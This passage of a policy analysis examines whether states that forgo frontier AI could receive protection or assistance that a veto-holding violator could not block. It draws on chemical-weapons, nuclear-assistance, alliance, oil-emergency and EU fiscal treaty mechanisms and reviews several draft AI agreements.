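Under the convention, a party that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 members) vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. Russia's 2022 complaint might have led to an inspection under such a rule, since only three of the fifteen Security Council members voted against it. The rule makes it hard to protect a guilty state, but it also lets governments harass innocent states more easily. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

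The OPCW cannot order sanctions or send troops. In especially grave and urgent cases, its Executive Council refers the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Permanent members of the Security Council can still veto action there, as Russia and China did when they blocked sanctions over Syria. OPCW members can suspend a violator's rights in the organisation by a two-thirds vote. They did this to Syria in April 2021, even though Russia voted against it.

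### How states have used Article X

Ukraine has come closest to testing the procedure. In the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, Ukraine (2022) told the Executive Council that it reserved the right to request assistance if anyone threatened it with chemical weapons. *Ukraine Seeks Protection Against Possible Chemical Attack* (Quinn, 2022) describes a letter Ukraine sent the OPCW on 18 March, asking the convention's parties for detectors, protective equipment, antidotes and advice. Donors were to arrange delivery with the Ukrainian embassy in The Hague. That summer Ukraine reported that it had also requested technical help from the OPCW's staff, under clauses that require no vote.

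The response was quick. By early April the United States had given $250,000 and France $949,000 to an OPCW trust fund for this work. The American charity Direct Relief delivered more than 220,000 vials of atropine, a drug that counters nerve agents, at the request of Ukraine's health ministry. The OPCW has kept up its support, and in 2025 it trained 136 Ukrainian experts, delivered seven chemical detectors and made two technical visits to the country.

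By October 2025 Ukraine had counted almost 11,000 cases in which Russian forces used munitions containing hazardous chemicals, and 2,862 soldiers who had sought medical care. Russia denies using chemical weapons. OPCW teams confirmed that samples from the front contained CS, a tear gas, but did not determine who had used it. Since Article X covers riot control agents used as a method of warfare, Ukraine could have made a formal request for assistance. No such request from any state appears to have reached a vote in the Executive Council. Ukraine may have seen little reason to pursue one, because it was already getting equipment and training by simpler routes.

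The procedure also has little money behind it, hardly enough to equip a city's hospitals. The voluntary fund for assistance held €1,681,131 at the end of 2025, with contributions from 48 states, according to OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). The American and French contributions to a separate fund in spring 2022 were worth about two thirds of that sum.

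Every party must do at least one of three things to support the system: pay into the fund, agree in advance to supply help on demand, or declare what help it could offer. Only 82 of the 193 parties have done any of these. Just two, Iran and Peru, have signed supply agreements, and some of the declared offers have expired. The other 111 have not blocked assistance, but a majority vote to provide it achieves little if few governments have supplied anything to send.

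### Help after a nuclear accident

Governments negotiated the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency within months of the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant in April 1986. A party that needs help can ask any other party, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state that receives the request must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. No international body votes on the request or determines who caused the emergency.

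The convention covers much of the practical aid that Resolution 984 mentions. A party can request experts, equipment and materials, or ask another country to treat its injured or take in people temporarily. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory, and the two governments settle who pays. Parties also tell the Agency in advance what they could provide, and the Agency maintains a network of registered national teams. In 2022 it used this network to match Ukraine's requests for equipment with other countries' offers.

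A party to the convention can ask for help even if the emergency began outside its territory, so a country in the path of a neighbour's fallout qualifies. It is less certain whether the convention applies to a nuclear attack, because the text does not mention weapons or define a "radiological emergency". The wording is broad enough to include an attack. A government willing to help would have no reason to dispute that reading, and a reluctant one could simply refuse to help.

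### Alliances and the choice of each ally

When someone attacks a NATO member, Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. As under Article 51 of the UN Charter, the allies need only report their measures to the Security Council, where three of them hold vetoes and could block an order to stop.

The allies first invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The next day they declared that the article would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and on 2 October they confirmed that it had. NATO sent radar aircraft to patrol American skies. The war in Afghanistan began under American command, and each ally chose what to contribute.

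NATO's joint measures require consensus, however, so a single ally can delay them. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, Turkey asked for help with its defences. Belgium, France and Germany held up the planning for several days because they thought it would imply that war was inevitable. The other allies moved the decision to a committee on which France did not sit, and Belgium and Germany then agreed. The dispute did not stop the Netherlands, which had separately decided to lend Turkey air-defence missiles.

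The mutual assistance clause in the Treaty on European Union, Article 42(7), sounds stronger because it obliges members to help a victim of armed aggression "by all the means in their power". When France invoked it after the Paris attacks of November 2015, it negotiated the help with each government separately, and no EU body decided what each one owed.

The Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence pact among American states, gives more power to a majority. Its members can impose diplomatic and economic sanctions by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds even those that voted against it. The only exception is that no state has to use armed force without its consent. In a dispute between American states, the parties directly involved have no vote.

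The members used these powers in August 1960 to impose sanctions on the Dominican Republic, whose government had supported an attempt to assassinate Venezuela's president. Article 53 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise "enforcement action" by regional bodies. The Soviet Union asked the Council to approve the sanctions. Approval would have implied that the Soviet Union could veto similar measures in future, but the Council only took note of the sanctions. American states had therefore imposed binding sanctions without the Council's authorisation, though countries elsewhere had no duty to join in.

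### Who decides, and what the victim receives

| Treaty provision | Trigger | Who decides | Blocking coalition | Form of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VII | A request and a finding that a violation has exposed the state to danger | Security Council | One permanent member, or seven members of any kind | Assistance of an unspecified kind |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VI | A party's complaint | Security Council | One permanent member, or seven members of any kind | An investigation |
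| Chemical Weapons Convention, emergency measures | Proof of casualties and an urgent need | Director-General | None | Antidotes, equipment and advice, within available resources |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, further assistance | A request and an investigation | Executive Council, by simple majority | 21 of 41 members | The same kinds of help on a larger scale |
| 1986 nuclear assistance convention | A request | Each state that receives it | None, but each state can refuse | Experts, equipment, medical care, temporary relocation |
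| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5 | An armed attack on an ally | Each ally | None for individual help; any ally for joint measures | Whatever each ally thinks necessary, including force |
| Rio Treaty, collective sanctions | Aggression or another threat to an American state | Two thirds of the parties | Just over a third of the parties | Binding sanctions; force only with each state's consent |

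Help that no single state can block is mostly relief and expertise. Governments can accept a majority vote, or even one official's decision, to send antidotes that a donor has already offered, because the shipment costs little and is unlikely to draw the donor into a war. None of these treaties lets a majority send another country's soldiers to fight. Even NATO's members, which have a common command and decades of joint planning, each decide for themselves whether to send troops.

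Sanctions fall between relief and military force. States that impose them lose some trade but rarely expose themselves to attack, and under the Rio Treaty governments agreed that a majority could require them to impose sanctions. The treaty is therefore the most useful precedent for a victim whose attacker holds a veto, because sanctions are the form of help that a veto weakens most. But the treaty covered only one region, where the United States was by far the strongest member and had little reason to expect a vote against itself.

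## Who could block help under an AI agreement?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and four of them have no permanent seat on the Security Council. Frontier AI is more concentrated. The United States and China develop most of it, and both have a veto. If a state agreed to do without frontier AI and relied on the Council for protection, either of the two governments best able to use that AI against it could block help.

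### Which countries develop frontier AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Among the other permanent members, France has one well-known developer, Mistral, and Britain is home to Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. Russia has no developer near the frontier.

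A government could break an AI agreement by building a system it had promised not to build, or by using an AI system to attack a state that had none, for example by shutting down its power grid. Few countries could build a frontier model, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips. Many more could use AI in an attack, because several Chinese companies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and thieves may copy the weights of others. The attacker might then be a small state or a criminal group that no permanent member wanted to protect, and an assurance that depends on the Council would be most likely to work in that case. But the most capable systems would still be in the United States and China, which can both veto Council action.

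Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the companies behind advanced AI chips are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that many steps in production depend on one to three firms. This gives these five countries the most leverage over a violator, but only the United States has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and Taiwan is not even in the United Nations. They could stop selling to a violator without the Council's approval, though the other four would find this much harder if the violator were the United States, because they depend on it for their defence.

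A victim would also need practical help, such as engineers to restore its networks and early warning of the flaws an attacker was exploiting. The companies best able to provide this are mostly American or Chinese too, so some of the most useful help would come from the countries most likely to violate the agreement.

If the United States or China were accused, it could veto Council action, just as it could after a nuclear attack. Self-defence would be a weaker substitute than in the nuclear case. Many governments accept that a cyberattack can count as an "armed attack" under Article 51 if it does the kind of damage that bombs do. An attack that paralysed a banking system or manipulated an election would probably not meet that test, so other states would have less legal freedom to use force on the victim's behalf.

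### What the Council has done about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, with Britain in the chair. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported creating a UN body for AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyansky, doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all, and Brazil's representative thought the General Assembly was a better place to do so.

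The United States called a second meeting in December 2024, and South Korea a third in September 2025. At the third, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. None of the three meetings produced a resolution, and the Council does not appear to have adopted one on AI since. It has never had to decide whether an attack with AI, or the secret training of a dangerous system, would be a threat to the peace under Article 39.

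The General Assembly has gone a little further. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses published research and cannot inspect data centres.

These debates show less about the veto than the votes on Ukraine or Syria do, because nobody has yet asked the Council to act against a particular state over AI. But an American government that objects to a UN role in general is unlikely to accept one in which the Council could judge American conduct. The two leading powers made their most relevant commitment at a meeting between their presidents in November 2024, rather than in the Council. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

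### What states that hold back would receive

Any promise of protection would therefore have to come from an AI agreement itself. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the fullest draft of one. The draft would prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require inspectors to approve those that use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban applies to everyone, including the United States and China, so the draft does not divide its members as the NPT does. But both countries could keep using their existing models, and a state without such models would still be exposed to them.

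In return, members would mainly get access to AI chips, which they could use under supervision and non-members could not buy. Scher and colleagues also mention "security" as a benefit that might encourage states to join, but do not explain what it would consist of. An appendix comes closer to an assurance, describing a possible first stage in which the American and Chinese leaders would declare a policy of "no first use" for AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals and elections. This would be a kind of negative assurance, though the two leaders would not be making it specifically to states that had given up frontier AI. The appendix also presents the stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

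Belfield also relies on chips. He proposes an international agency to set and monitor safety standards for frontier AI, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement", which he calls an NPT for AI. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed to meet the standards. A state that met them could buy the chips and train frontier models, so it would accept regulation without having to renounce anything. The nearest equivalent in the NPT is Article IV, on sharing peaceful technology. Belfield accepts that critics may say the scheme is as unequal as the NPT, and that chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

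The nearest thing to a full negative assurance appears in Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". These are secure processors attached to AI chips, which could prove to outsiders how the chips had been used, or refuse to run forbidden work. The two researchers suggest that leading AI states might offer "sovereignty guarantees", of which they describe two kinds:

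- A state could promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. This would protect only countries with nuclear weapons and the allies they shelter.
- A state could promise not to deploy powerful new non-nuclear weapons that threatened others. This would also protect countries with no nuclear protection.

Aarne and Petrie call both ideas speculative and point out their weaknesses. Outsiders would have to monitor a country's entire research effort to check the first promise over the long term, since nobody knows in advance which discovery might lead to a new missile defence. The weaker state might also accept the promise while few dangers were known, then be too far behind to bargain when a new one appeared. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect weaker states to prefer a different deal, made early, in which the leading states cap their own AI development,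 share their models or give others a veto over new training.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers are already in a position it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A country outside the race may benefit if the threat of sabotage prevents a monopoly, but nobody has any obligation to it. The paper also recommends keeping advanced chips away from "rogue actors", a group in which it includes small pariah states.

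Finke asks when the parties to an agreement should relax its limits. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and expects them to press all other countries to join. He describes how the parties would be held to the agreement, but doesn't include a promise to protect states that comply.

The incentives and penalties in these five works are mostly meant to stop anyone from building a system. They do not include a positive assurance, which would promise help to a state attacked with one.

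### Who would find a breach

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any member could accuse another. The accused member would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer did not satisfy the accuser, the matter would go to an Executive Council. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree on every "proactive" decision.

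Either could therefore refuse a challenge inspection of its own data centres, because the text doesn't bar an accused member from voting. Presumably either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, since the article on disputes sets no separate voting rule. This is odd, because Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their draft omits that treaty's rules that an inspection goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it, and that the accused state can't take part in that vote.

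One reason for the choice is that neither country would be likely to join a body in which others could outvote it. Another is that each would keep its own means of finding out the truth. The draft's technical staff must give all their information to both governments, which would also rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. Washington might therefore learn of a hidden Chinese data centre without a formal finding. A third country would have no right to the staff's information. The Executive Council could invite selected members to its discussions and show them sensitive material, but it would not have to.

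In one situation under the draft, the same power to block favours caution. A training run between the two thresholds needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can stop the run by withholding consent.

The other proposals are less specific about who would judge compliance. Belfield would have his agency monitor compliance, and refers to states "determined to be compliant", but he doesn't describe a vote for determining it. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, in which case China could not block a finding but would have no reason to accept one. Finke recommends a new organisation to specify when the limits can be relaxed, but does not ask it to judge violations. In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, the chips would supply much of the evidence and each government would draw its own conclusions. Hendrycks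 and colleagues also leave the judgement to each rival.

Aarne and Petrie also work out when a leading state would have a reason to cheat. They give the value of keeping the agreement as 1, and conclude that cheating does not pay as long as

V × (1 − c) × p < 1

where V is the value of winning the AI race, c is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p is the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first cheater's chance of winning stays below about 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56 percent, which a modest head start might exceed.

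This model has only two players. A state that had agreed to hold back would suffer if either of them cheated, but the calculation does not include its losses. An assurance to such a state would need some other support, such as a penalty that made V smaller.

### Who would respond, and who could stop them

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council that finds a breach could require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The United States and China could each block any of these measures. But any member with credible evidence may take protective action alone as a last resort, and the others promise not to retaliate.

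The draft therefore lets countries get around its own veto, but few would be able to. A small state cannot realistically bomb a data centre in Texas or disable one in Inner Mongolia. It might well be the target of a strike, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The Executive Council would review each strike afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block any criticism of its own strikes. Scher and colleagues base the right to strike first on Article 51, but it is uncertain whether that article permits force before an attack. Members could at least agree among themselves not to object, but their agreement would not bind a country that had never joined.

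The arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues describe has no council. Rivals can escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. A project's owner must expect an attack if any one rival considers the risk unacceptable. Nobody can veto that attack, even if it is mistaken. The arrangement protects third countries only incidentally. If the two great powers decided to tolerate each other's projects, a state without the means of sabotage would have no way to stop them.

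Belfield would leave the response to the countries that export chips. Because chips become outdated within a few years, a state that lost its supply would soon fall behind. Cutting off supply would work best against a medium-sized importer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has later allowed some, so China has already borne much of this penalty. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least give China a way to earn back access. To penalize the United States, the other exporters would have to act together and risk their alliance with it.

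Only Finke gives the Security Council much of a role. He considers a favourable case, in which the parties hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can switch it off, but assumes the ordinary one, in which a violation might lead to sanctions or go to the Council. The signatories he imagines include four of the five permanent members, and the Council could do little against those four. He acknowledges that the great powers would comply mainly out of concern for their reputations. They could also withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

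In Aarne and Petrie's simplest version, states retaliate individually, as they would under most treaties. In a more ambitious version, the chips enforce an agreed set of rules, and changing the rules requires a digital signature from every member of a group of "approvers", probably the major powers. Any approver could then block a new restriction. Majority voting would avoid this, but they expect major states to insist on a blocking share. If a change needs k out of n votes, a state with at least n − k + 1 votes can block it alone.

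| Proposal | Offer to states that hold back | Who finds a breach | Who responds | Who can block the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Supervised use of chips; unspecified "security" | Executive Council | Executive Council, or any member alone | The United States or China in the Council; nobody if a member acts alone |
| Belfield | Access to chips | An international agency, by an unspecified procedure | Chip exporters | No formal veto, but a major exporter can keep selling |
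| Finke | No protection specified | No body specified | Signatories, or the Security Council | Any permanent member, in the Security Council |
| Aarne and Petrie | Possible promises not to deploy threatening technology | Each state, using evidence from chips | Each state | Nobody for retaliation; any approver for new chip rules |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No promise | Each rival | Each rival | Nobody |

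### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Many critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear history to AI, and collected the main objections. Critics say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

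Belfield argues that AI development can be detected because, although a finished model may be intangible, training one requires huge buildings, enormous amounts of electricity and rare chips. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls, far more than for many steps in chip production. This is a good argument for monitoring who trains frontier models, but it depends on his assumption that progress will keep requiring more computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a computing limit that was safe when the treaty was signed would soon be too loose.

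Belfield's answer does not help with attacks. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to tell whether a frontier model, a weaker one or a team of human hackers broke into its power grid. A promise of help after "an attack with frontier AI" would therefore have a much less certain trigger than Resolution 984. A government could also deny responsibility for what a private company's system had done.

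The economic objection may be the most serious for anyone designing an assurance. A country that gives up nuclear weapons keeps its reactors and loses little it would have used in peacetime, but one that gives up developing frontier AI might lose income and depend on foreign suppliers for as long as the agreement lasts. Protection from attack would not make up for these losses, which is perhaps why so many of the proposals offer chips.

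Hatz replies to the critics that comparing nuclear weapons and AI can be useful even where they differ, because we can learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. Her argument fits the veto particularly well, since the Council's voting rule would protect an American or Chinese violator whether the weapon was nuclear or an AI system.

She also reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They add that the major powers do not yet have a comparable understanding about AI. If that is right, states asked to hold back today would be seeking assurances from two governments that have not yet settled what restraint they expect from each other.

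## Can an AI assurance be designed so that the violator cannot block it?

An AI assurance would be a promise of non-use or help to a state that agrees not to develop frontier AI. Each government keeps or breaks a promise of non-use by itself, so no vote can block it. A promise of help is easier to block. The main proposals for AI agreements do not include a promise of help, so any design for it is hypothetical. Its parts can come from treaties on chemical weapons, oil and public debt, but nobody has tried them in this combination.

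### Five decisions between an attack and help

Under Resolution 984, the Security Council would take most of the formal decisions about a victim. An AI assurance could split the work into five decisions and give them to different people:

1. receiving the victim's complaint
2. finding out what happened
3. declaring the trigger met
4. ordering the help
5. delivering it

If help depends on all five, a violator needs to block only one. For example, taking away its veto over sanctions would do little good if it could still stop the investigation that the sanctions depend on.

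The members of an agreement could choose among four rules for each decision. They could give some members a veto. They could require a qualified majority (a set share above half, such as two thirds). They could authorise an official in advance to decide alone. Or they could use a reverse trigger, so that a proposed step goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. The table gives a judgement of how each rule would probably work if the violator were a member and, in the veto column, held a veto.

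| Decision | Veto | Qualified majority | Delegated official | Reverse trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the complaint | The violator can refuse to hear it | The violator's friends may refuse to hear it | The official registers it at once | Adds delay and little else |
| Finding the facts | The violator can prevent an inquiry | Undecided members can prevent one by abstaining | Fast, but one person faces all the pressure | An inquiry starts unless many members openly oppose it |
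| Declaring the trigger met | The violator can clear itself | Carries political weight but takes time | Fast, if the test is mostly technical | The official's finding stands unless members overturn it |
| Ordering help | The violator can refuse it | Suits costly measures that need wide support | Suits relief within a fixed budget | Suits sanctions that members agreed in advance |
| Delivering help | The violator can hold up shared supplies | Members may vote for help that nobody sends | The official can send only what he or she controls | Works only if the goods already exist |

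Receiving a complaint requires almost no judgement, so an official should do it. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model. When a state requests a challenge inspection, the Director-General checks only that the request meets the formal requirements, and must help the state correct it if necessary.

A reverse trigger, under which an inspection goes ahead unless it is stopped, suits the investigation. Under the same article, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Its discussions must not delay the inspectors. Inspections under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues are much easier to obstruct. They need American and Chinese consent, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspection team, so an accused state could delay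 an inspection by objecting to the inspectors.

Governments may still leave an easy procedure unused. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross, who asked why the United States had not demanded an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical facilities to bomb them in 2018. A great power with its own intelligence and missiles may see little need for inspectors. A small state without either would have more reason to request an inspection, though it might fear angering the accused state.

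### Who declares the trigger met

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 and gave this decision to its staff. According to the IEA's own history, industrial countries had needed unanimity in an older organisation to respond together to the oil crisis of 1973–74, so any member could have blocked an effective response. The founders wanted to keep politics out of the next emergency. Under their treaty, if the staff find that members' oil supplies have fallen or will fall by at least 7 percent, members must cut demand and share oil unless their governments vote to stop this.

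Stopping it takes about three quarters of the member countries, with at least 60 percent of the voting weight. When the history appeared in the mid-1990s, neither the United States alone nor the European Union's members together could have stopped it. The procedure takes at most 24 days, which is tolerable for oil but far too slow for a blackout.

The 7 percent test requires judgment, because the staff have to estimate how much oil the market has lost. In 1980 the agency's executive director told governments that strikes and ordinary market fluctuations would not count. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the agency still found no shortage. The Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) called the threshold arbitrary and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if asked to share their oil.

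The European Union has a similar reverse trigger for fines. Under *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, a chapter of the EU's budget rules, the European Commission recommends a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP for a country that has failed to correct an excessive deficit. The fine stands unless member governments reject it by qualified majority within ten days.

The test came in July 2016, when Spain and Portugal faced fines. Gros (2016) points out in *The second death of the Stability Pact* that finance ministers would have needed a two-thirds majority to stop the fines, but the Commission itself cancelled them. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, said that sanctions "would not have been understood by the public", DW reported. Sacher's doctoral thesis examines this case and three others between 2013 and 2018, involving Belgium, France and Italy. The Commission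 could have proposed sanctions in all four but never did.

The reverse vote had made it hard for governments to protect one another from punishment, so the decision not to punish moved to the body that had to start the procedure. An AI assurance would have the same weakness if one official could decline to make a finding. A deadline would help. If the official published nothing within a set number of hours, the agreement could treat the trigger as met for emergency relief but not for sanctions.

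The trigger matters as much as who applies it. A victim may never be able to prove that its attacker used frontier AI, or who the attacker was. The official should therefore have to confirm only that somebody broke into a computer system and caused a stated amount of harm before the victim receives relief. The promise would then cover some attacks by ordinary hackers and cost more to keep. Sanctions would still require members to identify the attacker.

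### Counting the votes

Suppose a body of 15 members decides whether to help a victim, no member has a veto, and sending help takes ten votes. If the violator is a member and it and four partners withhold their votes, the other ten members can still send help. With a fifth partner, only nine remain and the proposal fails. The partners can simply abstain, which has the same effect as voting against help.

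Under a reverse trigger, help goes ahead unless ten members vote to stop it. The violator now needs nine other members to join it in voting openly against helping the victim.

| Rule in a 15-member body | What stops help | Partners the violator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The violator has a veto | One vote against | None |
| Ten votes to send help | Six members withhold their votes | Five |
| Ten votes to stop help | Ten members vote to stop it | Nine |
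| Ten votes to stop help, and the violator may not vote | Ten of the other 14 members vote to stop it | Ten |

Undecided governments account for much of the difference between the ordinary rule and the reverse trigger. If seven members want to help, three want to stop the help and five abstain, the victim gets help only under the reverse trigger.

Barring the accused from voting achieves little. If help needs ten votes, five partners can block it with or without the ban. The ban makes a difference only under the reverse trigger, where it raises the number of partners needed to block help from nine to ten.

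Six of the drafts that Russia vetoed in the Security Council between 2017 and 2024, on subjects ranging from chemical attacks in Syria to weapons in space, allow a rough comparison. Five had at least ten votes in favour and would have passed under a ten-vote rule without a veto. The sixth, on sanctions against Syria, had nine. No more than three members voted against any of the drafts, so a reverse trigger would have carried all six easily. But some governments may have voted yes because they knew that Russia would block the result anyway.

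The violator's alliances matter too. The United States might find five partners among governments that depend on it for defence, and China might find five among its trading partners. Finding nine would be much harder for either country, unless the agreement gave most of the seats to that country's partners.

### Help that needs no later vote

Governments can avoid some of these votes by handing over the help before anyone attacks. IEA members have to hold emergency oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains that companies, the government or a special agency can hold the oil. Other members review each country's arrangements every five years. The members still decide together when to release stocks to the world market, but they already hold the oil.

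A state that had given up frontier AI could keep generators, spare transformers and clean copies of the software that runs its power grid and hospitals. If it owned them, it could use them without anyone's permission. The parliaments of the donor states that paid for them would have voted on the money in peacetime, when helping carried little risk of a quarrel with a future attacker.

Money is easier to store than transformers, but it is also easier to freeze. A relief fund would need a bank that no likely violator controls, and written instructions to pay when the official declared the trigger met. In practice, whoever holds the account decides whether the money is released, as Russia found when European governments froze its central bank's assets. Splitting the fund among accounts in different countries would be safer than keeping it in one.

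Computing capacity is the hardest kind of help to place in advance. The victim's engineers would want AI systems that could search damaged networks for intruders and repair faulty software. But the chips that run such systems can also train new ones, which the state has promised not to do. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A useful reserve would probably exceed that limit, so inspectors would have to check that it ran only existing models.

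The supplier might also switch the reserve off. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement that could prevent this, in which the leading state would place the model on another state's secure chips. The recipient could then use it privately, and the supplier could not take it back. This depends on secure hardware that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie warn that hidden flaws in a chip's licensing system might let the countries that designed it restrict other countries' chips. Even a reserve that nobody could switch off would become outdated, and a two-year-old model might miss a new attacker's methods.

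Individual states could also make separate promises. One might offer 50 engineers within a day, another satellite links, and a third a line of credit. No other government could veto these promises, though each state could break its own. If five states made such promises and each independently had a 60 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that at least one would help is about 99 percent, and the chance that at least three would is about 68 percent.

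But real governments watch one another. If all five waited for a signal from Washington and then acted alike, the chance of any help would fall back to 60 percent. A victim would therefore do better with promises from countries with different allies and suppliers than with more promises from a single bloc.

### An attack on a power grid

The following invented case combines these choices. A country of ten million people has given up frontier AI. At two o'clock one January morning, intruders use a frontier model to find unknown flaws in the software of its power grid. They disconnect dozens of substations and erase the control computers, and four million people lose electricity. The government suspects a permanent member of the Security Council.

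In the redesigned assurance, an official must order relief if an intrusion has left at least a tenth of the population without power for six hours. Stopping the relief takes votes from ten of the 15 members. All the times in the table are assumptions.

| Time after the attack | Council-routed design | Redesigned assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The government writes to the Council's president and asks friendly states for help | The government registers a complaint and opens its own stores of generators and spare equipment |
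| Hour 3 | Diplomats discuss when to meet | A technical team on permanent standby begins to examine the network's records remotely |
| Hour 6 | Council members wait for instructions from their capitals | The team confirms an intrusion, and the official releases money and opens the reserved computing capacity |
| Hour 12 | The Council meets in public, and the accused state blames criminals | The accused state and its partners call a vote to stop the relief but get only four votes |
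| Hour 24 | Twelve members vote for an inquiry, and the accused state vetoes it | Engineers arrive from states that made separate promises |
| Hour 48 | The sponsors drop a draft on sanctions because they expect another veto | Engineers rebuild the control computers from clean copies |
| Hour 72 | Engineers from friendly states are at work, but there is no official account of the attack | The technical team publishes its first findings without naming an attacker |

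The two columns differ less than one might expect from the voting rules. Friendly governments can send engineers under either design, and a victim with rich and willing friends might recover almost as quickly through the Council. In the first few hours the stored equipment matters most, and a government could buy that without a treaty. The new rules add prompt money and an investigation that the suspect cannot prevent, which would most help a victim that was poor or had few friends.

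The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid supports the emphasis on preparation. That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, and staff restored it by operating substation equipment by hand. Ukraine quickly blamed Russia, but American prosecutors did not charge Russian military officers until October 2020. If relief had depended on agreement about who the attacker was, it could have come years too late.

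Sanctions would come more slowly in the redesigned assurance. Members could agree in advance that if investigators named the attacker after some weeks, they would stop selling it AI chips and chip-making equipment 30 days later unless ten members voted otherwise. This resembles the rule that restored the UN's sanctions on Iran, except that no single member could force the sanctions through by vetoing a resolution to stop them.

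Sanctions imposed under the AI agreement, rather than by the Security Council, would bind only the agreement's members, so the attacker could still buy from everyone else. The sanctions would hurt an attacker most if the members included the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them.

### Objections to a design without a veto

The United States and China might refuse to join any agreement that lets others outvote them, just as the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto under the Baruch Plan. Pressuring them to join could also backfire, as Finke argues that a state becomes more likely to violate an AI agreement if it keeps too little of its sovereignty.

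The best reply is that relief does not require the two governments to give up much. Each could keep full control over its own contribution, so long as it could not stop others from contributing. Other countries could also start providing relief without them. The oil agreement offers some precedent, since the United States accepted a procedure it could not stop alone. But it joined as an importer that expected to benefit, not as a likely target.

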